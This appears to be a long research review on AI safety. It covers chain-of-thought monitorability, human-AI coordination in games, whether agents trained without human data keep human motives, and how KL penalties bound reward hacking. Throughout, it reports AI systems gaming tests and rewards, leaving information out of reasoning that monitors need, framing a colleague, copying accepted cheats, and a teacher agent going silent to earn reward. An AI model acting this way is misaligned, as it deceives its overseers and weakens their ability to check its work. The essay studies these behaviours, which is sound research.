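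This loss of visibility has little to do with language drift. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) found that models reason better without written working when their base model predicts text better, and that some architecture changes have the same effect. draganover's *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (2026) collects further evidence of a strong correlation between predicting text well and reasoning without written working. Pretraining on human text gives a model human words to reason in, but better pretraining also makes it less reliant on writing them out. The acceleration in OpenAI's pretraining during 2026 may therefore have made its models harder to monitor even if their English stayed ordinary.

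RL matters more for whether a model can control what its reasoning reveals. In March 2026 OpenAI reported that models were surprisingly bad at this, and that they got worse with more post-training and longer reasoning. Its November study found that RL and training on model-written text can increase control. The effect may depend on what the RL rewards, so the March result is no longer very reassuring. AISI's tests found that recent models are better than earlier ones at leaving out what they are told to, though they still struggle to do this over tens of thousands of words. Because the tests used explicit instructions, they do not show how often models leave things out unprompted.

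OpenAI has seen a similar change in Astra. According to its documentation, quoted in The Stack, Astra's chain of thought contains less evidence of its misbehaviour, and is often shorter and leaves out information the monitor needs. OpenAI has found no sign that the model hides one line of reasoning inside text about something else. It also judges Astra less likely than its predecessor to break security and safety restrictions, so a model that is harder to monitor does not necessarily behave worse.

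AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) concludes that several properties that make monitoring possible are weakening. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) add in the accompanying technical report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, that some are weakening faster than they had expected.

Some evidence suggests that developers could slow or reverse the trend. *Monitorability as a Free Gift* (2026) argues that RL with verifiable rewards can itself make a model's written reasoning easier to monitor. Pachocki hopes to combine reading the chain of thought with monitors that directly access the network's internals.

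In *Monitorability Is Trainable*, Bakker and Anwar (2026) describe a more direct remedy, an extra stage of training that rewards the model when its working helps a reader predict its output. Suppose a reader who hasn't seen the working gives the model's eventual answer a probability of 0.1, and one who has seen it gives 0.8. The working has then supplied ln(0.8/0.1) = 2.08 nats of information. The method needs no monitor during training, so the model gets no practice at fooling one. It improved monitoring in all three models Bakker and Anwar tried it on, whose earlier training had made their working less useful to monitors. One had been trained to compress its working, one had been trained against a monitor, and one had been fine-tuned on synthetic documents.

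Those models still wrote in something close to human language. A private code could also be highly informative about a model's answers, so it could earn this reward. The method seems better suited to a model that leaves things out than to one whose words have changed meaning.

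## Why agents trained only with each other fail with people

People who work together rely on other conventions besides language. *Diverse Conventions for Human-AI Collaboration* (Sarkar, Shih and Sadigh, 2023) defines a convention as an arbitrary solution to a recurring coordination problem, such as driving on the left. Agents that train only with each other also settle on conventions, but the people they later work with may not share them.

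Training agents only with each other does little harm in two-player zero-sum games, where an opponent's mistakes can only help. It can fail when both players share one score, as Carroll, Shah and colleagues (2019) show with a small example in *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination*. In the competitive version, the agent picks the branch that guarantees 3 points against perfect play, and gets 7 when the person makes a mistake. In the cooperative version, it picks the branch that earns 8 if its partner follows up correctly, but the partner makes a mistake and they get 1, the lowest possible score.

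Self-play also explores less in cooperative games than in competitive ones. Jha, Carvalho and colleagues (2025) explain in *Cross-environment Cooperation Enables Zero-shot Multi-agent Coordination* that a competitive agent keeps earning reward by exploiting its opponent's weaknesses, so both sides have to keep changing. Once two cooperating copies find a routine that works, neither gains by trying something else on its own.

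### The lever game and other-play

Hu, Lerer and colleagues (2020), in *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination*, reduce the problem to a game in which two strangers each pull one of ten levers without communicating. They get a reward only if they pull the same lever. The reward is 1.0 for nine of the levers and 0.9 for the tenth.

An agent that trains with a copy of itself soon settles on one of the 1.0 levers and earns 1.0 every time. A second agent, trained separately, also settles on a 1.0 lever, but often a different one, because nothing distinguishes the nine. The two agents match with probability 1/9, so they earn 0.11 on average. They would have earned 0.9 if both had pulled the 0.9 lever, the only one that stands out. Agents trained in self-play never choose that lever because they can earn 1.0 with a copy.

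*Other-play* changes the training partner. A symmetry of a game is a relabelling that leaves its rules and payoffs unchanged, in this case any reshuffling of the nine 1.0 levers. The agent practises with a copy of itself whose levers have been reshuffled at random:

π* = the policy that maximises the average of J(π₁, φ(π₂)) over all symmetries φ

J is the expected score, and π₁ and π₂ are the two players' parts of the policy. If the agent pulls the 0.9 lever with probability q, its average score is

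0.9 × q² + (1 − q)²/9

This gives 0.11 when q is 0, 0.25 when q is 0.5, and 0.9 when q is 1. In 30 training runs, other-play agents earned 0.9 both in training and with strangers.

Hu and colleagues prove that other-play is the best rule for designers to agree on, provided the levers have no meaningful labels. People usually have such labels. Two friends who lose each other in New York may both head for the same landmark, because they know which places other people think of first. An agent without human data lacks that shared background.

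### Secret codes in Hanabi

In the card game Hanabi, players cooperate to build five coloured stacks, for a maximum of 25 points. They see each other's cards but not their own, and they can give a limited number of hints, such as pointing out all of a partner's blue cards. Regular partners can agree on extra meanings for these hints.

Swapping the colours leaves the game unchanged, which gives it 120 symmetries (*Equivariant Networks for Zero-Shot Coordination*, 2022). Hu and colleagues therefore shuffled the colours separately for each player during training, so that a code based on a particular colour would fail. They trained 12 agents with each method and had every pair play 10,000 games. Some agents also had to predict whether each of their own cards was playable.

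| Training method | Score with training partner | Score with separately trained agents |
|---|---|---|
| Self-play | 23.97 | 2.52 |
| Self-play and other-play | 23.93 | 15.32 |
| Self-play and card prediction | 24.09 | 17.65 |
| All three | 24.06 | 22.07 |

One self-play agent hinted a colour to mean "discard your first card", but its partner interpreted the hint as "play your second card".

Hu and colleagues then recruited 20 people from a board game club, none of them experts, to play one game with each of two bots. They averaged 15.75 points with the best other-play bot and 9.15 with a leading self-play bot. They lost all their lives in 45% of games with the other-play bot and 85% with the self-play bot.

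The self-play bot in this test averaged 20.99 with agents that differed from it only in their random starting point, so it was not among the worst cases in the table. Separately trained agents can therefore coordinate with each other and still baffle people.

Other-play does not remove every secret code. One agent used a hint of any colour to mean "play your fifth card", which still works when the colours are shuffled. *A New Formalism, Method and Open Issues for Zero-Shot Coordination* (2021) gives a simpler case, a lever game with two rounds. Players who match in the first round can then either both repeat their choice or both switch. The two plans score equally under other-play, but a player who repeats will fail to match a partner who switches.

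The designer also has to know the symmetries, which are hard to compute in general. *Expected Return Symmetries* (2025) presents a method that learns them instead. *K-level Reasoning for Zero-Shot Coordination in Hanabi* (Cui, Hu and colleagues, 2022) does without them by training a series of agents, each learning to play well with the one before, and reports competitive results.

### Overcooked with human partners

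In Carroll and colleagues' version of the video game Overcooked, two cooks share a kitchen. They put three onions in a pot, wait for the soup, and deliver it on a dish for 20 points. Sixty people played with one of three kinds of agent. Self-play agents, which had trained only with each other, scored significantly worse than agents trained with an imitation of human players, built from about eight recorded games per kitchen.

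In a ring-shaped kitchen, the self-play agents usually expected everyone to circulate in one direction, and kept bumping into people until the people gave way. In another kitchen, they used only one of the two pots and stood waiting for soup while their human partner filled the other. The gap was smaller than in simulation, probably because people worked out the agents' habits and adapted.

*OvercookedV2* (2025) found the same failure between separately trained AI agents. In one kitchen, all the self-play agents scored about 200 when paired with themselves, but some pairs of separately trained agents averaged less than one delivery. In another, cramped kitchen, agents did about as well with unfamiliar partners as with their training partners. The failure seems to arise when a kitchen allows several incompatible routines.

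Training with varied partners helps agents work with people, even if none of those partners is human. In *Collaborating with Humans without Human Data*, Strouse, McKee and colleagues (2021) trained 32 self-play agents separately and saved untrained, half-trained and fully trained copies of each. They then trained a new agent to work with all the copies, a method they called Fictitious Co-Play. In a study with 114 people, this agent scored higher than both a self-play agent and an agent trained with a human imitator, and people preferred it to both. The imitators learned from only five human games per kitchen, split between two models, so this was not a strong test of what human data can do.

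Much of the benefit came from practising with poor players. With a simulated human partner, an agent that had also trained with poor players made 10.6 deliveries per game, while one that had trained only with fully trained partners made 4.7. Self-play agents therefore fail with people partly because they have never practised with beginners.

Making training partners differ in useful ways is also hard. One approach rewards each new pair of agents for doing badly when they play with existing agents. Sarkar and colleagues found that such agents may learn a "handshake", such as leaving a plate in an odd place, and ruin the game if their partner does not respond. To prevent this, they start agents from positions reached with a mixture of familiar and unfamiliar partners, so that a handshake no longer identifies who is playing. An agent trained with the resulting partners scored above human level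 when paired with people.

Partners can also want different things. *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* (2023) tested agents in a kitchen where onion soup is quicker to make, with a scripted partner that only put tomatoes in the pot. An agent trained with Fictitious Co-Play scored 15.6 with this partner, while an agent that had practised with partners pursuing many different hidden rewards scored 277.9. With real people, the second agent was the only one that added tomatoes to a pot already containing some. But its designers had to list the events a partner might care about, such as picking up an onion.

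### Unfamiliar partners in unfamiliar places

Carroll and colleagues suggested that self-play might work better if an agent had to learn many kitchens at once. Jha and colleagues tested this with a program that can generate about 10¹⁷ solvable kitchens. Their agent practised only with itself, then played with 80 people in two kitchens it had never seen. It scored higher than Fictitious Co-Play, which had trained in those kitchens, but lower than E3T, the leading method for a single kitchen. People still rated it the better partner, and it collided with them least. Fictitious Co-Play and E3T both scored zero in 100 new kitchens.

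Agents trained in varied surroundings still form conventions. In *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination*, Zhang, Liang and colleagues (2026) examined several agents trained with Jha's method. At the same spot in the ring-shaped kitchen, some preferred to go clockwise and others anticlockwise. They therefore trained a new agent with a varied set of these partners across many kitchens, and had it predict what would happen next. In a simple foraging game with new partners and new locations, it scored about twice as much as an agent trained with Jha's method. In a study with 73 people, it scored highest among agents trained with six different methods.

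This agent adjusted to its partner's ability. With a well-trained partner, it put its onion in the nearest pot and left the partner to fill the other. With a weaker one, it walked to the other pot so that at least one soup got started. *Shaping Zero-Shot Coordination via State Blocking* (Kang, Lee and colleagues, 2026) creates variety more simply, by blocking off parts of a single environment, and also reports good results with people.

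Pretraining on human text does not solve the problem by itself, because people have no convention for many situations. Hayler, Chirra and colleagues (2026), in *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents*, gave language models a game in which Alice sees a cat or a dog and Bob has to guess which. A correct guess earns 10 points and a wrong one loses 10. Alice can signal for free with a light, or give up 5 points to let Bob see the animal. If Bob is equally likely to read the light either way, signalling earns 0 on average, while showing him the animal guarantees 5.

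Many models signalled anyway. Gemini 3 Pro switched the light on for a cat because it thought this was the usual mapping, but GPT-5.2 took a lit light to mean a dog and called that "the natural convention". More capable models did not reliably do better. Two smaller models found the safe choice, and the newer GPT-5.6 Sol paid to reveal the animal far less often than GPT-5.2. Giving all the agents the same written principles of coordination led them to choose the guaranteed 5.

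### Diplomacy and human-regularised planning

Diplomacy mixes cooperation with competition. Seven players move armies and fleets at the same time and compete for a majority of 34 supply centres. In the "no-press" version they cannot send messages, so they must infer from each other's moves who is an ally.

*No-Press Diplomacy from Scratch* (2021) introduced DORA, an agent trained without human data. It decisively beat top human players in a two-player version of Diplomacy, France against Austria. In the seven-player game, six copies of DORA easily beat a single copy of any other bot, but one DORA among six copies of another bot did slightly worse than earlier agents that had learned from human games. Its developers concluded that it had settled on a way of playing very different from the human one. When they started the same training from a model of human play, the resulting agent beat earlier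 bots both when one copy played against six and when six played against one.

Self-play can undo what an agent has learned from human play. In *No Press Diplomacy* (2019), Paquette, Lu and colleagues trained an agent to imitate more than 150,000 human games, then trained it further by self-play. According to *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (2022), the self-play made the agent stronger among other self-play agents but weaker among agents that imitated people.

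*Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search* (2021) describes piKL, a method that maintains human influence on an agent's choices while it plans. In Diplomacy, a network trained on human games proposes up to 30 likely actions for each player. The search then favors actions that score well after subtracting a KL penalty for departing from the network's probabilities. A number λ sets the size of the penalty.

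Suppose people choose move A 90% of the time and move B 10%, and the search estimates that B's value is 0.05 higher than A's. With λ at 0.1, the agent plays B about 15% of the time. With λ at 0.001, it plays B almost always. In tests on 226 human games, piKL with λ at 0.1 predicted people's moves as accurately as pure imitation and scored much higher in play.

Diplodocus, the agent from the 2022 paper, combines this planning with self-play. It uses a range of values for λ because some players stick more closely to common habits than others. In a 200-game tournament with 62 people, two versions of Diplodocus ranked first and third. Meta's Cicero, also from 2022, added a language model to negotiate with players. Over 40 games in an online league, it scored more than twice the human average.

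### Why coordination does not settle what an agent values

In the lever game, Hanabi and Overcooked, both players receive the same reward. An agent that pulls the wrong lever has the same goal as its partner and fails only because it wrongly predicts what the partner will do, so poor coordination is not evidence that an agent has bad goals.

Good coordination is weak evidence of good motives. Strouse and colleagues warn that their method does not guarantee an agent aligned with its partners' preferences, intentions or welfare. Even the agent that learned to help with tomato soup accommodated its partner because doing so raised the game's score, which it was trained to do. In Diplomacy, a good model of human habits helps an agent choose its allies and judge when to turn on them.

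## Whether human norms and motives survive

An agent can predict people well and work smoothly with them without caring what happens to them. Researchers disagree about whether an agent that learned without human data would ever come to care, largely because they disagree about where a system's motives come from.

### What an agent learns from watching people

Byrnes asks readers to imagine seeing a man called Ahmed in a queue and learning that he wants ice cream, that he gets it after a few minutes, and that nobody minds. These facts give an observer a reason to queue only if the observer already wants ice cream. Understanding what Ahmed wants doesn't change this, since a hunter also works out what an animal wants before killing it.

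Most people learn facts from the scene, but they also like to fit in, and if they admire Ahmed, they may feel that they should join the queue. Byrnes attributes this to innate social drives, which he regards as part of the human brain's reward function. An RL agent has only the drives that its designers put into its reward. If the agent is rewarded for sales, it will learn what customers hope for and fear, and use that to sell. Byrnes therefore expects such agents to be indifferent to people by default and to act kindly only when doing so increases their reward.

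A language model acquires its conduct by imitating text. During pretraining, seeing that the next letter is "a" makes the model more likely to write "a" in the same place, which *Foom & Doom 2* calls the "magical transmutation of observations into behavior". People have no such mechanism and imitate only when they want to. For example, someone may take up skateboarding because a friend does it, or avoid it because an enemy does. A pretrained model needs no motive to imitate, so text by and about kind people makes it write kindly.

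Byrnes's argument depends on three assumptions: social motives have to come from the reward, ordinary rewards don't supply them, and good conduct won't carry over from situations where it is rewarded to situations where it isn't. The third is the most doubtful, because neural networks do form habits. Suppose an agent deals with 100 customers and earns 1 from each by being honest. Cheating earns nothing from the 95 who would notice and 10 from each of the other five. An agent that is always honest earns 100 and one that always cheats earns 50, so training favours honesty, which may become a habit with all 100 customers. But an agent that can pick out the five and cheat only them earns 95 + 50 = 145. If the agent keeps learning, the habit will protect those five only until it tries cheating one of them.

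A commenter on Byrnes's post similarly suggested that RL may leave an agent with a collection of pulls and aversions and no coherent plan for getting reward. Byrnes replied that it doesn't matter whether an agent is ruthless because it is thinking about its reward or because ruthlessness seems right to it. That is true of a ruthless agent, but some of the aversions RL produces could still be kind ones.

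### Distress signals and mutual dependence

Silver and Sutton are more hopeful, since they expect agents to respond to human distress. For this to work, the agent has to recognise distress and have a reason to reduce it. People also have to show distress before the damage is done, which a pensioner would not do if an agent were losing their savings without their knowledge.

A callous agent can also be good at noticing distress. Byrnes cites Jon Ronson's book *The Psychopath Test*, which describes sessions that were meant to teach psychopaths empathy but taught them to fake it. Silver and Sutton's example of a learner from experience, a dog, doesn't settle the matter, because breeding gave dogs an interest in people before they learned anything.

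AI agents that don't care about people could still cooperate with them if each depended on the other. A shop that needs its customers has good reason to treat them fairly, and societies tend to change their rules when cheating becomes advantageous. Matthew Barnett, who has debated this with Byrnes, argues that even selfish AIs would usually gain more from trade than from conflict.

Byrnes agrees that an agent can cooperate without friendship or compassion, just by weighing costs, benefits and its reputation. But he objects that such an agent will stop cooperating once that no longer serves its interests. European settlers could have profited from trading with Native Americans, but many profited more by killing or enslaving them and taking what they had. Working adults could rob their retired parents, but most don't, because they want their parents around.

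Commenters on his post added that peace is the better choice only when war harms even the winner and wealth is hard to seize. Very capable AIs might change both conditions. They might also cooperate with each other and leave out people, who would have little to offer them. The argument from dependence is therefore strongest for early agents, which will need people to run their data centres and pay their bills.

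### Characters learned from text

*The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) explains in more detail where conduct comes from in systems that do start from human text. In one example, Linda asks her former colleague David to recommend her for a job, and he writes a lukewarm reference because he wants the job himself. To continue such a story well, a model has to represent what David wants. Pretraining therefore teaches it to simulate a huge range of characters, including real people, fictional people and robots. Later training refines one of these characters, the Assistant, which is the one users mostly deal with. Anthropic, where all three researchers work, says that human-like behaviour appears to be the default and that it wouldn't know how to train an assistant that wasn't human-like.

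The account explains some odd results. Models trained to write insecure code began to express a wish to harm people, and a model trained to use archaic names for birds started saying that the United States has 38 states. Marks and colleagues suggest that training on an answer makes the Assistant more like whoever would give that answer. A person who sabotages code is more likely than most to be malicious, and one who uses old bird names probably lives in the nineteenth century. In a technique called *inoculation prompting*, the user's prompt asks for insecure code, and training on the same code no longer makes the model broadly malicious, because complying with a request reveals little about character.

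Other evidence includes a Claude model running a vending business that told a customer it would deliver the goods in person, wearing a navy blue blazer and a red tie. Researchers have also found features inside a model that respond to sycophancy or secrecy in human writing. Strengthening one makes the Assistant itself sycophantic or secretive.

Marks and colleagues are unsure how complete their account is. The network might have its own aims and play the Assistant only when that serves them, or it might be more like a simulator with no aims. In either case, an agent without pretraining would have learned no characters to play, so the account gives no reason to expect it to have human motives.

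### How much reinforcement learning the characters can withstand

*Foom & Doom 2* uses invented figures to illustrate how much of a current model's ability comes from imitation. An untrained network might write a difficult proof with probability 10⁻⁵⁰. Pretraining raises this to 0.1%, human feedback to 1%, and RL on checkable answers to 30%. On a logarithmic scale, pretraining contributes log₂(10⁴⁷) ≈ 156 bits and everything after it only about 8.

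Byrnes divides a pretrained model's behaviour into three kinds: nice behaviour that stays nice, nice behaviour that would turn into betrayal given the chance, and rude or incoherent behaviour. Human feedback removes most of the rude and incoherent behaviour, but raters can't tell the other two kinds apart. RL on checkable tasks then rewards success by any means, which he expects to favour the treacherous kind.

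In *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI* (2026), where ASI stands for artificial superintelligence, Byrnes argues that this problem can't be avoided for long. He thinks a system has to choose actions by their results to go far beyond human knowledge. Either language models will remain imitators and a different kind of AI will overtake them, or developers will alter them until they also choose actions by their results.

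Byrnes imagines sealing millions of language models in a virtual world for thousands of years, then opening it to find that they have developed new sciences. Something in that world would have to decide which ideas to keep, and over the centuries its choices would dilute what the models had learned from people. A commenter objected that humans developed new sciences with their social instincts intact, so a good enough imitation of humans might too. Byrnes replied that today's models can imitate what a person knows but not how a person learns over months.

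The dilution is plausible, but he hasn't shown that it would affect motives. A rule that keeps theories with accurate predictions selects theories rather than motives, and scientists have worked under such a rule for centuries without becoming ruthless. The danger is greater when training rewards power directly. *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, which Evan Hubinger of Anthropic published in November 2025, gives the example of an AI chief executive. Whatever its goals, an agent running a business for years does better if it gathers money and influence. Hubinger thinks that enough training of this kind could create a new, coherent agent instead of bringing out a character the model already had. In early 2024 he put the chance of catastrophe by this route at 20–25%, and the chance of catastrophe from accidentally selecting a bad character at 10–15%. When the paper came out, developers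 had done little of this training.

Pachocki reported in September 2026 that strong optimisation can corrupt a model's good tendencies without removing them. A model whose thoughts are generally aligned can, if trained hard enough on very difficult objectives, learn to justify whatever achieves the goal. For example, a model that has learned not to break into computers might reason that a particular break-in is a security test. Pachocki thinks this probably happened in recent cybersecurity incidents involving another company's model, but gives no measurements. He also judges GPT-6 Astra to be significantly better aligned than its less capable predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, so this erosion isn't inevitable with each new model.

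### From reward hacking to wider misconduct

In a November 2025 Anthropic study, MacDiarmid and colleagues gave a model information about ways to fool automatic tests, either in its prompt or in extra training documents, and then used RL to train it on programming tasks where those tricks worked. The model learned to cheat and then misbehaved in unrelated tests. As the persona account predicts, the misconduct was much less likely to spread when the training prompt described the cheating as acceptable.

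Golechha, Black and Bloom of the UK AI Security Institute tried to reproduce this with open models in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* (2026). They left three loopholes in their programming tasks. For example, a program could exit with a success code before the tests ran, or return an object that tested as equal to anything. In one version, they described the loopholes in the prompt and asked the model not to use them. All four models still learned to use them in most runs.

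Wider misconduct was much less consistent. After learning about the loopholes from documents, an Olmo model with 7 billion parameters framed a colleague in 65% of trials of one test, but misbehaved in at most 5.5% of trials on each of three others. A second run of the same training produced a model that framed the colleague in 39% of trials. When the researchers combined the documents with the prompt, the largest model, GPT-OSS-120B, behaved better than before.

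The effect of the prompt's wording did not clearly replicate either. Across six wordings tried on the small Olmo model, misbehavior on two of the tests was highest when the prompt permitted cheating, the opposite of what Anthropic found.

Golechha and colleagues suggest that their models may have just memorised the three tricks. They also think open models may have a weaker sense of identity, and so may not go from "I am a model doing bad things" to "I am a bad model". If misconduct spreads through that step, its spread depends on human data, because the model must have learned from people that those who cheat tend to be bad in other ways. An agent that had never read human text would lack this association, so both its cheating and its honesty might stay confined to the tasks where they were rewarded.

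The results also bear on Byrnes's assumption about habits. Nobody rewarded these models for framing a colleague, so a pretrained model's conduct can carry over to situations where it isn't rewarded. Good conduct could presumably carry over too.

### Cheating learned from other agents

Agents can also pick up misconduct from each other without any further training. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) ran 17 experiments with about 20,000 agents, most of them copies of one OpenAI model. Each agent received a programming problem with a faulty test that correct code would always fail. Vaid instructed the agents not to write code to fit the tests, and to stop and explain if they couldn't complete the task.

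When working alone, 7% of agents cheated. In teams, agents could read their teammates' submitted code, which a program marked as accepted if it passed the tests. Of the agents that saw an accepted cheat, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work.

Vaid compares this to research on conformity, which finds that people break a rule more readily when they see others break it with approval. Approval did matter here, as adding a line saying that an audit had reversed the acceptance cut cheating from 96% to 68%. But most agents still cheated, perhaps because the record also showed them how. When an AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, 59 of the 172 agents who saw them cheated anyway. An agent that copied only what worked would have had little reason to copy a rejected cheat. Unlike Byrnes's observer of the queue, these models seem to have directly copied what they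 saw.

Honest agents also had some influence. When the record contained an unmarked cheat, a warning from an honest agent reduced the number of cheats from 54 in 84 to 18 in 84. But once the system had accepted the cheat, 82% of agents cheated despite a warning.

The habit of cheating was not very durable. Agents that had seen a cheat accepted cheated on a new problem in the same conversation 70% of the time, compared with 32% for those that hadn't. The rate fell to 39% when a new agent took over with only the first agent's notes. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the rest, but every agent followed the rule on the next problem.

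Models also differed widely. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat. This result may not hold in other settings, since Vaid cites another study in which an earlier Claude model copied cheats far more often than GPT-5.5. All the tasks were programming problems, and Vaid planted the first cheat in most experiments.

In a DeepMind experiment with 100 agents, cheating began without being planted. According to The Next Web's *100 DeepMind agents were told not to cheat. 14% did anyway*, one agent discovered that it could redefine the symbols in a theorem so that an unproven conjecture became trivially true. The platform added the fake proofs to a shared library, where other agents found them while looking for good technique. The agents "solved" their last 34 problems in 27 minutes, tbreak reports. About 24% of the agents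 acted as whistleblowers, and some audited the fakes, warned others or filed complaints, but they had no way to enforce the rule against cheating. The models had apparently learned from human text to police cheating as well as to copy it.

The spread is harder to measure outside experiments. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* describes agents that picked up exploits from a message board. Those agents probably found the board only because they were already looking for ways to cheat, so the board may have encouraged misconduct that had already begun.

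### What human data passes on

Conformity is one of several traits learned from human data that a developer might be glad to lose. Others come from stories about machines. When researchers made Claude Opus 4 begin its reasoning with a remark about hiding its secret goal, it wrote next that the goal was making paperclips. Marks and colleagues find it extremely implausible that any part of Claude's later training rewarded an interest in paperclips. The model had most likely been trained on text containing versions of Bostrom's thought experiment.

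*Alignment Pretraining* (2026) finds that text about AI affects what a model does as well as what it says. Pretraining on discussions of misbehaving AI can make a model behave worse, and pretraining on descriptions of well-behaved AI can make it behave better. The paper also cites evidence that models tend to revert to behaviour learned in pretraining when developers train them further, which would make both inherited vices and inherited virtues hard to remove.

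Training an agent without human data would remove both good and bad human traits that don't help it earn reward. Some of these traits are merely a nuisance. Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes expressed panic while playing Pokémon, and its decisions seemed to get worse when it did. An agent that learned only from reward would probably lose a habit like that, because it lowers the score. It would also have no fictional villains to copy. But it could learn to lie without human examples wherever lying worked, and it would have no reason to stay kind when kindness reduced its reward.

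Nobody can test this properly yet, because no general agent without pretraining exists. Byrnes says nobody has invented the RL algorithms such an agent would need. The closest evidence comes from older game-playing programs, such as one that paused Tetris forever to avoid losing. Byrnes says that people who built such programs know them to be ruthless by default. But a Tetris program doesn't model people, so it can't show how an agent that understood people would treat them.

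## Holding the system close to human behaviour

Learning from reward may not keep an agent's behaviour human, so developers can give it a human reference to stay close to. AlphaStar's developers penalised it for departing from human play, and piKL applies the same kind of penalty in Diplomacy while the agent plans.

### The best policy under a KL penalty

Let π_ref be the reference policy, such as a model that imitates people, and let r(a) be the reward for action a. The developer looks for the policy π that maximises

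Σ π(a) × r(a) − β × KL(π‖π_ref)

where β is the price of departing from the reference. Writing out the KL divergence and collecting everything under one logarithm turns this into

−β × Σ π(a) × log[π(a) / (π_ref(a) × exp(r(a)/β))]

The bottom of the fraction doesn't add up to 1 over all actions, so it isn't yet a policy. Dividing it by its total, Z, gives one, called π* here. The objective is then

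β × log Z − β × KL(π‖π*)

Only the second term depends on π, and it is best when the divergence is zero. The optimum is therefore

π*(a) = π_ref(a) × exp(r(a)/β) / Z

In the words of *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), the training "tilts the reference policy toward high-reward responses".

Suppose an honest action earns 0.5 and a cheat earns 1, and people cheat 1% of the time. With β at 0.5, the two actions have these weights:

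Honest: 0.99 × e¹ = 2.69

Cheat: 0.01 × e² = 0.074

The trained policy cheats 0.074/(2.69 + 0.074) = 2.7% of the time. The table compares this rate with the rates under weaker penalties and under a uniform reference, the only reference an agent without human data would have.

| Reference | Cheating in the reference | After training, β = 0.5 | After training, β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 1% | 2.7% | 60% |
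| Uniform | 50% | 73% | 99% |

The human prior makes a large difference at β = 0.5, but the stronger optimisation at lower β overrides most of it. At the optimum, training multiplies the odds of cheating by exp(0.5/β), which is 2.7 when β is 0.5 and 148 when β is 0.1. Keeping cheating at 2.7% with β at 0.1 would require a reference model that cheats only about once in 5,400 attempts. At DeepSeek-R1-Zero's β of 0.001, the multiplier has 218 digits. Real training stops long before it reaches the optimum, so the starting point still matters, but a penalty that small adds almost no protection.

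An action that the reference never takes stays at zero however much it earns. Language models, however, give almost every text some tiny probability.

### When the reference only imitates people

Developers can't calculate what people would do in every situation, so they usually hold the system close to a model trained to imitate people. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) shows that this doesn't guarantee the system will stay close to human behaviour.

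Suppose people never take a certain action, but the imitator has too little data to rule it out and assigns it a 5% probability. Imitation training reduces KL(people‖imitator), which here is only ln(1/0.95) = 0.05. An agent that copies the imitator exactly receives no penalty, yet its divergence from people, KL(agent‖people), is infinite.

Reinforcement learning can steer a system towards such gaps. Cohen and colleagues prove this for an idealised imitator that considers every computable rule for predicting people and favours the simpler ones. After any event that has never happened before, some policy earns nearly the maximum reward while diverging from the imitator by only a limited amount. That limit depends mainly on the length of the shortest program that describes the agent's goal and the event. More human data helps very slowly, by making the remaining unprecedented events more complicated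 to describe.

They also ran an experiment in which Mixtral, an open language model, played a student and an agent trained with RL played the teacher. The agent earned more reward the more positive the student's replies sounded, and had a fixed KL budget for the whole conversation. With a budget of 20 nats, the agent learned to say nothing. The student then said nothing either, and each empty reply counted as neutral, which earned the agent 0.5 out of 1. Starting the silence used much of the budget, but continuing it used little, because Mixtral assigns a high probability to a silent conversation staying silent. GPT-3.5, acting as judge, preferred the untrained teacher in 89% of comparisons.

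Making an event of probability p certain requires ln(1/p) nats of divergence from the reference, so a limit of 10 nats lets the agent always do something the reference does once in 22,026 conversations. Cohen and colleagues doubt that real teachers would keep silent even that often. The failure was bad teaching rather than a catastrophe, and the idealised theorem doesn't transfer directly to Mixtral, but the experiment shows an agent amplifying a behaviour that was unlikely under its human reference.

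The proposed remedy is a more pessimistic imitator. It keeps several plausible models of the person and gives each action the lowest probability that any of them assigns. If three models give an action 20%, 10% and 0%, the imitator gives it 0%. The probabilities can then add up to less than 100%, and the imitator uses the remainder as its probability of asking a person for help. As long as the true model is among the plausible ones, staying close to this imitator keeps the agent at least as close to the person. The requests for help become rare over time. Nobody yet knows how to build a practical version for a large language model.

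### Harmful plans made of ordinary steps

Training programs usually charge the penalty word by word and add the reward at the end, as the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes. At each token the charge is roughly

β × (log π(token) − log π_ref(token))

given the text so far. Once a plan is under way, its later steps may be exactly what the reference would write next. Asking for a supplier's bank details, updating a form and approving a payment are all routine office tasks, but together they can be a fraud. A plan that spends 10 nats over 1,000 words averages only 0.01 a word. Cohen and colleagues therefore advise developers to watch the total. When they made the conversations longer without raising the total budget, the teacher was silent at least as often.

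A model can also keep the penalty small by changing very few words. *Don't Peek at the Answer* (2026) argues that when the reward depends only on agreement between final answers, changing the answer itself incurs the smallest penalty. This fits the behaviour of the small Qwen model that correctly worked out 68.4 grams and then answered 0.

Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, propose comparing an agent with a reference policy by the situations it reaches as well as its actions. A car that always steers slightly left of normal never makes an unusual movement, but it soon leaves the road. Their penalty compares how often the agent and the reference reach each situation. It averages the ratio between the two frequencies instead of the logarithm of that ratio, so a situation that has become 1,000 times as common counts as 1,000 rather than 6.9. In four realistic settings,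 including traffic control and blood glucose regulation, this penalty achieved more of what the designers really wanted than the usual one did. It still needs a reference that reaches acceptable situations, and a description of each situation that includes whatever makes it harmful.

Very large errors in the reward cause a different problem. Suppose the reference model writes a certain worthless reply once in a million times, and the reward model mistakenly scores it at 100,000. An agent that writes it once in a thousand times raises its average reward by about 100, even if its other replies don't improve, and its KL divergence from the reference model is only 0.006 nats. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, prove that such policies exist whenever the errors are *heavy-tailed*, meaning roughly that extreme values are not very rare.

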